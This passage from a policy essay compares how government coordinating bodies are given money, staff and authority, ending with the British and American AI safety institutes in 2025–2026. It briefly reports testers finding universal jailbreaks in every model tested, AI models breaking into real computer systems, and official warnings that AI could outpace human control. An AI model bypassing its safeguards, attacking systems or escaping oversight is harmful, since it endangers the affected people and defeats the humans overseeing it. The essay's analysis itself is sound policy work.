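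His office also shows that staff and powers are separate matters. In August 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut its staff by more than 40%. Supporters of the cut saw the office as a bloated layer of management above agencies that already had plenty of analysts. They may have been right, since a coordinating office can be too big, but someone still has to know the agencies' programmes well enough to judge which $150 million they could do without.

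### A coordinator who held the money

The US Global AIDS Coordinator had the strongest budget power in this group. When President George W. Bush proposed a large programme against AIDS abroad in 2003, several American agencies already worked on the disease in poor countries, including the Agency for International Development and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each had its own staff, contractors and way of doing things. Congress authorised $15 billion over five years and put a single coordinator in the State Department, who held the rank of ambassador and reported directly to the secretary of state.

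The act made the coordinator responsible for overseeing all American resources for fighting AIDS abroad. In the countries where the programme concentrated its work, the coordinator approved all American activities against the disease and their funding. The coordinator could also transfer and allocate money to the agencies that did the work.

This arrangement has features of both kinds of money. Much of the programme's money came to the coordinator first, and agencies received it when their part of a country's plan was approved. The coordinator therefore did not need to take money from other agencies' budgets. An agency that wanted to expand its AIDS work had a strong reason to cooperate, because the money could go elsewhere if it refused. The drug czar, by contrast, had to argue over money that others held.

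The programme paid for the treatment of millions of people, and deaths from AIDS fell steeply in many of the countries where it worked. Neither the drug czar nor the intelligence director can claim results nearly as good. But the coordinator's control over spending came together with a great deal of new money and a president who cared about the result, and effective drugs had also become far cheaper. A committee handing out the same billions would have saved many lives too, and it is impossible to know how many fewer.

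The task was also easier than most. Nearly everyone involved wanted to treat more patients, success could be counted, and because the money was new, one agency could gain without another losing much. AI safety policy has fewer of these advantages. Ministries disagree about whether to restrict a product, and nobody can count the accidents that a restriction prevented.

Central control also makes a programme easier for a government that loses interest to stop, because most of the money depends on one set of approvals. The State Department folded the coordinator's office into a new global health bureau in 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, including the AIDS programme for a time, and it later closed the Agency for International Development, which had carried out a large part of the work. The freeze would have hit separate programmes too.

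The table compares the powers of the four American offices as Congress first designed them, except for the drug office, for which it gives the powers as they stood in 1993.

| Office | Its own money | Power over other agencies' money | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug czar | $17.5 million for operations | Certifies budgets or refuses to | The president and his budget office have the last word |
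| National Cyber Director | None at first, then $21 million | Reviews budgets and advises on them | Cannot block a budget |
| Director of National Intelligence | Pays for a central office | Determines the national intelligence budget proposal and moves limited sums | Ceilings on transfers without consent |
| Global AIDS Coordinator | Controlled much of the new AIDS money | Approved activities and allocated funds | Needed large new appropriations |

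### The better-supported kind of money

Of the two kinds, a body's own budget has the better evidence, at least for the part that pays for staff. Bolton and colleagues studied thousands of reviews at a single office, Bednar compared many agencies, and both found that capable staff get work done faster. The early months of the cyber director's office are consistent with that. The evidence is much thinner for giving a body its own money for programmes, such as a shared laboratory for testing AI models. The case for doing so rests mostly on the reasoning that each ministry would like another to pay for them.

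The evidence on giving a coordinator authority over other agencies' budgets comes from a handful of cases, and the results are mixed. Certification of drug budgets produced only modest gains. The intelligence director can move only limited sums, so large agencies can usually protect what they have. The AIDS coordinator is the impressive case, but it is also the one where the effect of the authority is hardest to separate from the effect of the money. Nobody has tested a strong version of this authority without a large increase in funds, so these cases don't show that it doesn't work.

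Power over budgets also requires staff to use it well, whereas staff can be useful without that power. Someone who can block a ministry's software budget has to know whether the ministry really replaced its old passwords, and the threat of a block gives the ministry a reason to say that it did. The optimistic forecasts made under strict budget rules suggest that ministries may overstate their progress. A government with little money for AI coordination would do better to pay for ten capable people before it gives anyone a veto over other ministries' spending. If it can afford more, a modest fund that the coordinator allocates to agencies for agreed safety work looks easier to run than control over their budgets, and much easier to get through a cabinet.

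## When do committees without resources succeed, and well-resourced bodies fail?

Some committees have managed without the ten capable people they are advised to hire, though the advice assumes they can't. American auditors have described groups with no money of their own that still got agencies to change what they did, while some large new departments coordinated poorly despite their rank, staff and budgets.

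### Three groups with no budget

GAO's *Managing for Results* (2014) examined four American interagency groups. Three had no budget, and their members participated in them as part of their ordinary jobs.

The Rental Policy Working Group dealt with a plain case of duplication: several departments subsidised the same rented buildings, and each inspected them separately. A White House council brought the housing, agriculture and treasury departments together in 2010, and they tried out a single inspection that would satisfy all three. The group said that the trial's second round, in six states in 2013, avoided 120 duplicate inspections.

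The Reentry Council, which the attorney general convened in January 2011, had 20 federal members and tried to help people leaving prison. One obstacle was that local housing authorities often believed federal rules required them to turn former prisoners away, so the housing secretary wrote to tell them that in many cases the rules did not. The third group, from the defence and education departments, worked on the schooling of military children, who often move and change schools. Officials counted it as progress that 47 states had signed a compact to make those transfers easier.

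These results are useful but small, and they left hardly anyone worse off. The members also had more resources than the lack of a budget suggests. Both chairs of the schools group worked in offices that already dealt with military families, so the committee's task was close to their normal work. The chair in the invented AI case had another full-time job that was not close to the committee's task.

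The fourth group, the Interagency Council on Homelessness, had a statute, an appropriation of $3.3 million and 18 full-time employees in fiscal year 2012. Between 2010 and 2013 the number of homeless veterans fell by about 24%, but Congress had also funded rent vouchers for homeless veterans, which must have caused much of the decline. The national count of homeless people later rose to about 770,000 in January 2024, when the council still had its staff. Neither number is strong evidence of how well the council coordinated. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the council cut to the minimum that the law required, and its employees soon went on leave.

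### How GAO chose its evidence

GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012) lists seven features that help agencies work together, including clear outcomes with a way to track them, lasting leadership, participants who can commit their agency's resources, adequate staff and money, and written agreements. GAO drew the list from interviews with 13 experts and from 45 of its own reports, which it picked by judgement from more than 300.

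For the 2014 study, GAO picked the four groups because its earlier work had found them successful. Choosing groups this way is useful for collecting ideas but doesn't reliably show what causes success. For example, all four groups had support from high-level leaders, but if most failed groups had it too, that support wouldn't explain why these four succeeded. GAO itself warns that its findings may not apply to every group, and it left out groups that respond to emergencies.

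GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) updated the list to eight practices, mainly by separating clear outcomes from accountability. Nine specialists and six officials who had won awards for their leadership confirmed that the practices remained valid. GAO then took examples from 58 of its recent reports, but it had searched partly for reports that applied its earlier list, so the examples were likely to fit. The field is also small. Frederick Kaiser, one of the 13 experts in 2012, had described the same kinds of groups for Congress in *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (2011).

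The 2012 study is more informative about failures. Two agencies that lend to rural businesses signed a memorandum in 2000, let it expire in 2003 and apparently never carried it out. A disaster recovery office brought together the right agencies, but they sometimes sent people too junior to make decisions. A presidential programme on hydrogen fuel worked well between agencies for several years, then faded when the president and Congress lost interest. GAO also found that groups often missed their main objectives when agencies contributed too little staff time. This finding agrees with the research on OIRA and on rule-making agencies, and GAO's auditors were not trying to prove that staff matter.

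However, GAO accepted that a few of its features may be enough in some circumstances. It did not say which ones, and nobody seems to have tested that.

By 2025, GAO was asking Congress to require interagency groups to write collaboration plans based on GAO's practices, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025). A plan costs little and forces members to say who will do what. It could also become another document that agencies sign and forget, like the rural lending memorandum.

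### Regulators who cooperate by choice

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is probably the closest thing to a light committee on AI that has run for several years. DRCF's *Thematic Innovation Hub* dates the forum to 2020. Its members are the four regulators that oversee competition, financial services, data protection and communications. It has a chief executive and a small central team, but it is a voluntary network and its members keep all their powers.

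Its best-documented work on AI is an advice service that ran as a one-year pilot from April 2024. A firm with a new product that fell within the remit of at least two of the regulators could ask one question and get one free, informal answer. Without the service, a start-up that wanted an AI model to give financial advice based on customers' messages might have had to approach the financial and data regulators separately and reconcile their answers.

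The service handled few applications. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that it received 30, answered nine in full and gave partial help to 11. It also published eight anonymised case studies for other firms to use. *Regulation isn't a roadblock*, by the DRCF's chief executive, Jones (2025), says the service helped 20 young businesses launch their products quickly. That figure evidently includes the 11 that got only partial help, and some of the 20 might have launched just as fast without the service.

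DRCF (2026) says the pilot "demonstrated the value of informal, cross regulator collaboration", but this is the forum's assessment of its own work. An outside evaluator would want to know what each answer cost, whether firms acted on it and whether the regulators later stood by it. The regulators have at least continued, opening a second service in October 2025 that covers one subject at a time, starting with AI agents.

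The forum also produces research. DRCF's *Annual Reports* list papers on AI assurance and synthetic media, and DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses how British rules might apply to AI agents. PPC Land notes that the 2026 paper does not set policy. For 2026/27, the DRCF plans a study of what consumers think about AI risks, a review of the measures regulators use to manage those risks, and a shared research programme.

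On Metcalfe's scale, most of this is communication and consultation, with some search for agreement. The forum cannot arbitrate. If the competition regulator wanted a large AI firm to share user data with its rivals and the data protection regulator objected, the forum could get both to explain themselves, but it could not make either give way. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that the forum get a statutory basis and a way to settle conflicts between its members, but the forum remains voluntary.

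The threat of a stronger body may even have helped to create the forum. In 2019 the same committee had called for a new Digital Authority to oversee the existing regulators, and those regulators set up the forum the following year. They had other reasons to cooperate, but they also had an interest in showing that they didn't need a supervisor.

Other countries have similar networks. Australia's, DP-REG, meets its counterparts from the UK, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands in an international group, according to DP-REG's *Foreword from the Chair*. The model has spread because it costs little and threatens nobody, so its spread is not evidence that it works.

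### A committee that its critics found too weak

The US Interagency Committee on Human Nutrition Research, which the health and agriculture departments have chaired jointly since 1983, took on a demanding task with few resources. In 2016 it published a national roadmap of the most important questions for nutrition research over five years. Officials from many agencies put substantial work into the roadmap, but the committee had no money to pay for the research and no power to make any agency change its own plans.

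In 2020 Sheila Fleischhacker and colleagues argued in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* that the country needed much stronger coordination, with dedicated staff and a budget. They proposed, among other things, a new federal office with authority across departments. Several of them had held senior posts in federal nutrition research, so they knew the committee's limits well, but they were also campaigning for their own field.

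The critics' diagnosis has some independent support. In 2021 GAO counted 200 federal efforts on diet and chronic disease, spread over 21 agencies, and suggested that Congress choose one body to lead a strategy. But staff might not have solved the problem. A secretariat could have tracked which questions on the roadmap researchers were studying, but it could not have persuaded the National Institutes of Health to move money from cancer to diet, the sort of change the critics wanted.

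AI research committees could easily end up in the same position. Agreeing on a list of open problems in AI safety is fairly easy when nobody has to cancel a project to fund work on them.

### What a new department costs

The Department of Homeland Security opened under Tom Ridge in 2003 with almost everything that advocates of a strong body ask for, including command of 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government operations that January, before most of the agencies had moved into the department.

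Four years later GAO checked the department against 171 expectations that Congress, the White House and the department had set. It had generally achieved 78 and failed to achieve 83, and GAO could not assess the other ten. The department had done better on its missions, such as securing ports and ships, than on its internal management. Its leaders had to spend time joining so many pay, computer and accounting systems, and also dealing with Congress, which had not reorganised its own oversight. The commission on the attacks of 11 September counted at least 88 committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the department.

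The worst failure came when Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had been independent until it joined the Department of Homeland Security, which was mostly concerned with terrorism. Federal help came late, and officials in Washington were slow to grasp how badly the city had flooded. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA inside the department but restored much of its autonomy and gave its head direct access to the president during disasters.

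This does not prove that the merger caused the failure. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent, and it improved greatly over the next few years under a better director, while still independent. State and city officials also made serious mistakes during Katrina. But the merger did not deliver the coordination its supporters had promised for this kind of emergency.

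British studies give a rough idea of what smaller changes cost. *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), from the Institute for Government, a London research organisation, put the direct cost of a new department at about £15 million in the first year, with up to £34 million more in lost productivity. The productivity figure is rough because few departments measure what their staff produce. An earlier study by the institute and the London School of Economics, *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), found that prime ministers often announced such changes with little preparation and that the disruption could last up to two years. Staff from different ministries also arrive on different pay scales, and raising the lower salaries to match costs money every year afterwards.

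If an official costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the £15 million would pay for a ten-person coordinating unit for 15 years. The new department would have to coordinate much better than that unit to be worth the money, and it might not last long enough to do so. Britain's Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills lasted from 2007 to 2009.

The Department of Economic Affairs, which Britain set up in 1964, is a closer parallel to an AI coordinator. It had high rank, since its first head was the deputy leader of the governing party, and a capable staff. It wrote a national plan for faster growth that involved most of the economic ministries, but the Treasury kept control of spending and taxes. When the pound came under pressure in July 1966, the government cut spending and the plan collapsed. The department's rank and staff did not help much once the prime minister sided with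 the Treasury, and it closed in 1969.

None of these departments is a fair test of a small staffed office, because they show the cost of moving whole organisations, which setting up an AI coordinating body doesn't require. The risk is that a government that wants to look serious about AI will choose the bigger reorganisation anyway.

### Objections to one strong body

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He noted that engineers build duplication into aircraft because a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. If each of *k* independent units fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *p*^*k*. Two independent teams that each miss one dangerous flaw in ten would together miss one in a hundred.

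The argument depends heavily on the teams being independent. Suppose that half of each team's misses come from flaws that their shared tests cannot detect. Both teams will miss all of those flaws, which are 5% of the total, plus a few others, for a combined miss rate of about 5.3%. The second team then cuts the misses by roughly half instead of by nine-tenths, and a third team would help very little. AI evaluators who use the same benchmarks, or who all depend on the developer for access, are probably closer to this case than to Landau's.

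Redundancy can also change how people behave. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in a 2004 article that extra guards may each work less hard because they count on the others. So Landau's case supports some duplication, mainly of judgement and method. This is compatible with coordination, since a coordinating body can let two teams test a model separately and bring them together only after both have reported. Requiring every ministry to use the coordinating body's tests would undermine that independence.

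Duplicating expert staff is harder to defend, because a coordinating body that hires its own AI experts takes them from the regulators that need them, as the AIDS commissions may have done with health managers. Borrowing people for a year or two and keeping the central staff small both reduce the loss. The regional Federal Executive Boards, for example, typically have one or two full-time staff from a host agency.

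Ministries may also decide that AI safety is now somebody else's job. GAO's four successful groups all divided responsibility for tasks among their members and recorded who was responsible, which seems to have guarded against this. In the Reentry Council, nine agencies led 12 subcommittees between them. Individual incentives can help too. According to GAO, when the State Department began assessing diplomats partly on their cooperation with other agencies, more of them applied for posts advising other parts of government. Officials thought the new criteria were part of the reason. The evidence is only suggestive, but the precaution requires almost no resources.

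The most serious worry is capture, in which a body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Companies can lobby one office more easily than eight. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion came first. An AI coordinator that also had to attract data centres would face the same conflict. But having several agencies is not always safer, because a firm can look for the friendliest one. Scholars such as Daniel Carpenter and David Moss have also argued that people often allege capture on thin evidence. Keeping investment promotion out of the coordinator's job and publishing its meetings with companies seem better remedies than leaving it without staff.

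### When a light committee is enough

The number of members matters, but perhaps less than the number who must agree on any one decision. The Reentry Council got results with 20 members, but it did its detailed work in subcommittees. Three of GAO's four groups began with the agencies most affected and added others later. Scharpf and Mohr's simulation favoured a similar approach. For AI, the data protection, medical and financial regulators could agree on a common incident form before showing it to anyone else.

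The members also need to want roughly the same thing. Replacing three inspections with one suited both the housing departments and the landlords. If one ministry gains from a decision and another loses, a committee without money has nothing to offer the ministry that loses.

Somebody senior also has to follow the committee's work. The attorney general chaired the Reentry Council's annual meeting, where each agency reported its progress in front of the others, and officials said this gave their leaders a strong reason to keep up with the work. A prime minister might get a similar effect by spending an hour a year at an AI committee's meeting and asking each ministry what it had done. The hydrogen programme suggests that the effect weakens as senior attention declines.

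Finally, the task should be fairly routine, so that delay does little harm and members can learn from repeating it. Agreeing on definitions, sharing test results and answering questions from firms all qualify, but deciding at short notice whether to switch off a product does not. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the US health and homeland security departments had met often to plan, and officials later said that the relationships they formed made the response much easier. But the two departments shared the lead and had not rehearsed how that would work, despite GAO's advice in 2007. When the virus arrived, they could not coordinate what they told state and local governments. A light committee on AI can avoid that mistake by agreeing in advance who decides in an emergency and rehearsing the arrangement once a year.

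## What do the British and American AI bodies show?

In 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems several times, so the British and American governments have had to make urgent decisions about AI instead of only rehearsing them. Each government has an AI safety institute to advise it. They announced the institutes within days of each other in November 2023 and gave them much the same job. Neither institute has a statute, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model. Their funding and political support have since diverged.

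### Eight times the money

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million earlier in 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's name changed again in 2026, after the president ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

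Congress gave the American institute $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a federal loan worth $5 million a year to the American institute, and says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both funding comparisons come from journalists rather than published accounts, but they agree fairly well, implying that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on its institute.

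The American staff have also had less job security. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written in early 2025, says nearly all of them were "probationary" employees, whom agencies can dismiss much more easily than other civil servants. On the first day of Trump's second term, the government's personnel office sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider dismissing such employees. The institute avoided these dismissals, but it could have lost nearly all its staff because of a memo that had nothing to do with AI.

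| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office since July 2026, previously DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department, though staff also report informally to the White House |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
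| Yearly money | Roughly $80–90 million, as press comparisons imply | $10 million, plus a loan worth $5 million a year |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small |
| Statute | None of its own | None; a bill is before Congress |
| Power over other agencies' budgets | None | None |

The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the American institute in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the institute would eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, agreed that more money would help, mainly because people who can test AI models earn far more in private firms.

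### What the testers found, and who listened

The British institute has published the fuller record, including a public report in December 2025 that summarised two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. Testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways to get round a model's safety rules. They found one for every system they tested, but this took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. The report made no policy recommendations.

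The American institute stopped publishing its assessments in 2026. In late 2025 it had compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. In spring 2026, the developer Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) reported in May that the institute would evaluate new models before their release. That month the Commerce Department removed the details of the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

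The best available comparison of results comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and a related model, Fable. Both developers listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the American one.

That difference is striking because the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing. But developers decide whom to credit, and the American institute may have reported flaws that nobody made public. Transformer also wants a stronger American institute, and its main funder supports AI safety research, but anyone can check the claim against the public system cards.

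Staff skill probably does not explain the gap. Many people in Washington consider the American institute's technical staff among the best in the government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

The American institute had more trouble getting anyone to use its work. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, and its institute seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, business leaders and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The institute's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, but the evaluations apparently had little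 effect on the outcome.

The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute's findings could reach the head of government through someone who understood them. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than its American counterpart. A decision that changed because of the institute's findings would be stronger evidence of influence than these contacts, but such decisions are hard to identify from outside.

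All this, including the British institute's testing record and Leung's two jobs, came before the institute's rank was raised. It still belonged to an ordinary ministry then, and a junior minister was responsible for AI.

### Britain moves its institute to the centre

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished DSIT, which was three years old. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new arrangement. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, joined the staff who serve the prime minister and cabinet directly. An enlarged culture ministry took over online safety and the Government Digital Service, while science and emerging technology went to the business ministry.

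Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became the first British AI minister to attend cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He did not become a full cabinet minister (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In Peters's terms, he falls somewhere between a minister without portfolio and a junior minister whose brief spans departments.

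The government argued that technology is part of every industry and public service, so policy on it should not sit in a separate ministry. DSIT also suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress in important areas, according to Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government. Another argument for the change is that an office close to the prime minister can put pressure on ministries. The Government Digital Service modernised many online services after 2011, and Ball attributes much of its early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments.

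Critics mainly complain that the change scattered AI policy while appearing to centralise it. Tom Loosemore, who helped found the digital service, noted that the culture ministry would oversee the government's AI incubator, the business ministry would handle AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the centre would have the AI Security Institute and the taskforce. Ball could not tell how much of this Narayan would run day to day, and worried that nobody would have a firm grip on the subject. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, said people who work on technology policy would have to speak to three times as many officials as before.

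The critics seem right about the divided responsibilities, but the division may harm the institute less than the rest of AI policy. The institute's testers moved as a group and did not have to merge with another team. By September the Cabinet Office was making announcements about the institute in Narayan's name as well as Burnham's, so Narayan evidently has some part in its work. The change still caused delay. In July a consultant who works with the government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done until September or October, and at the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

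Early in the new arrangement, in September, Leung gave up both of her full-time roles for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the taskforce, and the government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Much of the institute's access to the prime minister had depended on her holding both jobs. Its place in the Cabinet Office may help it keep that access, but its next chief technology officer will not automatically have the prime minister's confidence.

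In October, the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, along with £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Assuming the institute now spends about £60 million a year, the extra £120 million would raise its annual spending by half if spread over four years, or triple it if spent in one. The institute would probably struggle to find enough good testers to spend it all in one year.

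### A letter that reached Parliament in a day

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister. The next day the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' main points. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought this had brought models that improve themselves without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable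 systems.

The letter is the clearest sign that the institute can influence what the head of government says. It goes well beyond the 2025 report, which left policy to others. Burnham used the letter to support his plan for a G20 agreement on AI.

It is harder to say whether the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had already promoted the institute's work at the United Nations in September. A cyberattack had also just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI. If he had already decided to act on AI, he would still have found the letter useful.

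The same closeness could become a problem if a later prime minister wanted reassurance instead of a warning. No statute protects the institute's right to publish, and it is hard to contradict the prime minister from within the Cabinet Office. Publishing this letter has at least set a precedent that a later government would have to break in public.

### American duties that nobody could verify

American presidents gave federal agencies AI duties well before there was an institute to help with them. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements from two executive orders and a statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify that fewer than 40% had been met. Nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some that demonstrably used machine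 learning, had not published the required list of their AI uses.

Agencies may have met some of the requirements without telling anyone, so the true rate could be higher. But several requirements were to publish something, and an agency that published nothing failed to meet them. Neither executive orders nor a statute ensured that the work got done, and Lawrence, Cui and Ho saw the results as a sign that the government lacked the capacity to carry out its own AI policy.

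### From one adviser to a Super Intelligence Force

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI "czar" at the start of his second term. He was a special government employee, a temporary status for people who usually keep their private work. He left when his term ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Sriram Krishnan, another investor who advised the White House on AI, also left in 2026. Sacks had excellent access to the president but no department, and the post depended on how long he could stay. He remained influential after he left, as one of the people who fought over the controls on Anthropic's models, and he now serves on the president's council of science and technology advisers.

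On 4 October 2026 Trump replaced the single adviser with a group called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

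The Force's members are very senior. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists the vice president and the defence secretary as members. Ferguson's membership also shows how much more easily a president can bring an independent commission into his own coordination since the Supreme Court let him dismiss FTC members at will.

On present evidence, the Force is a committee of unusually powerful members with no resources of its own. All four leaders have demanding jobs elsewhere, and press accounts mention no separate staff or budget. The announcement did not say what authority the Force would have. Journalists have described a charter, but the White House had released no detailed information about the group when the Hindustan Times wrote about it.

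Clayton could probably lend it some people, since his office has a statute, a budget and many analysts. But the ban on shared funding would stop the member agencies from splitting the cost of a secretariat unless Congress agreed. His staff also know more about intelligence than about consumer protection or model testing, so a secretariat drawn only from his office would treat AI mainly as a security problem. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, already makes that complaint about the choice of Clayton and Michael, which he thinks favours secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights aside.

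The charter, as journalists describe it, requires the Force to report to the president within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. A group with no full-time staff would struggle to cover all of that well in four months. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study of the risks from the president's science and technology advisers, the council on which Sacks sits, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It discussed no new laws, but planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and a system for developers to warn the government about break-ins and other failures.

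Reuters reported that the Force had said developers "must" report security incidents, but a presidential task force cannot create a legal duty for companies by announcing one. Under its reported charter, the Force is to examine whether such a duty is needed, which suggests that no general duty exists yet. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work and is considering ways to verify their claims independently.

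In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. This could be an early success for coordination, since a department assigned named officials to the subject, or it could add another body that needs coordinating. Democrats in Congress are sceptical for a different reason. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

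### One small institute with many supervisors

Independent verification would need testers, and the government's best-known ones work at the American institute. Its leadership has been unstable throughout 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the institute alongside his own job.

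Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had meanwhile invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

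Supporters hope the shift will bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Their hope is reasonable, because the institute's tests seem to have had little influence when it worked only through the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry. But distance from the White House had not protected the institute, since the administration stopped it from publishing in June, four months before the planned move.

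Another weakness of the new arrangement is that it divides authority. Under the October plan, three of the institute's senior officials answer to two people in the White House, but the institute formally belongs to the Commerce Department and the Force coordinates policy. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross was among the four leaders Trump named for the Force. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, it is not obvious which of these people or bodies would decide whether to suspend the product.

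### A request that money could not prevent

Despite its larger budget, the British institute can test American models before release only if their developers choose to allow it. In September, de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations.

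On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners saw the models. This is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, although Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

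The cyber director's office has little formal power, even over other federal agencies' budgets. But the companies knew its request could plausibly become an order, because earlier in the year the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This is Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy applied to companies. The British institute had no comparable leverage, even though it was the best-funded body of its kind in the world.

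High political rank did not prevent the request either. Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before the report appeared and had spent the week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

De Zoete played down the loss of Mythos 5.1, saying that the institute tests a range of models that represent jumps in ability across the industry. If several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, testing one company's model shows a good deal about what the others' models can do. It shows less about the others' safeguards, because each developer builds its own.

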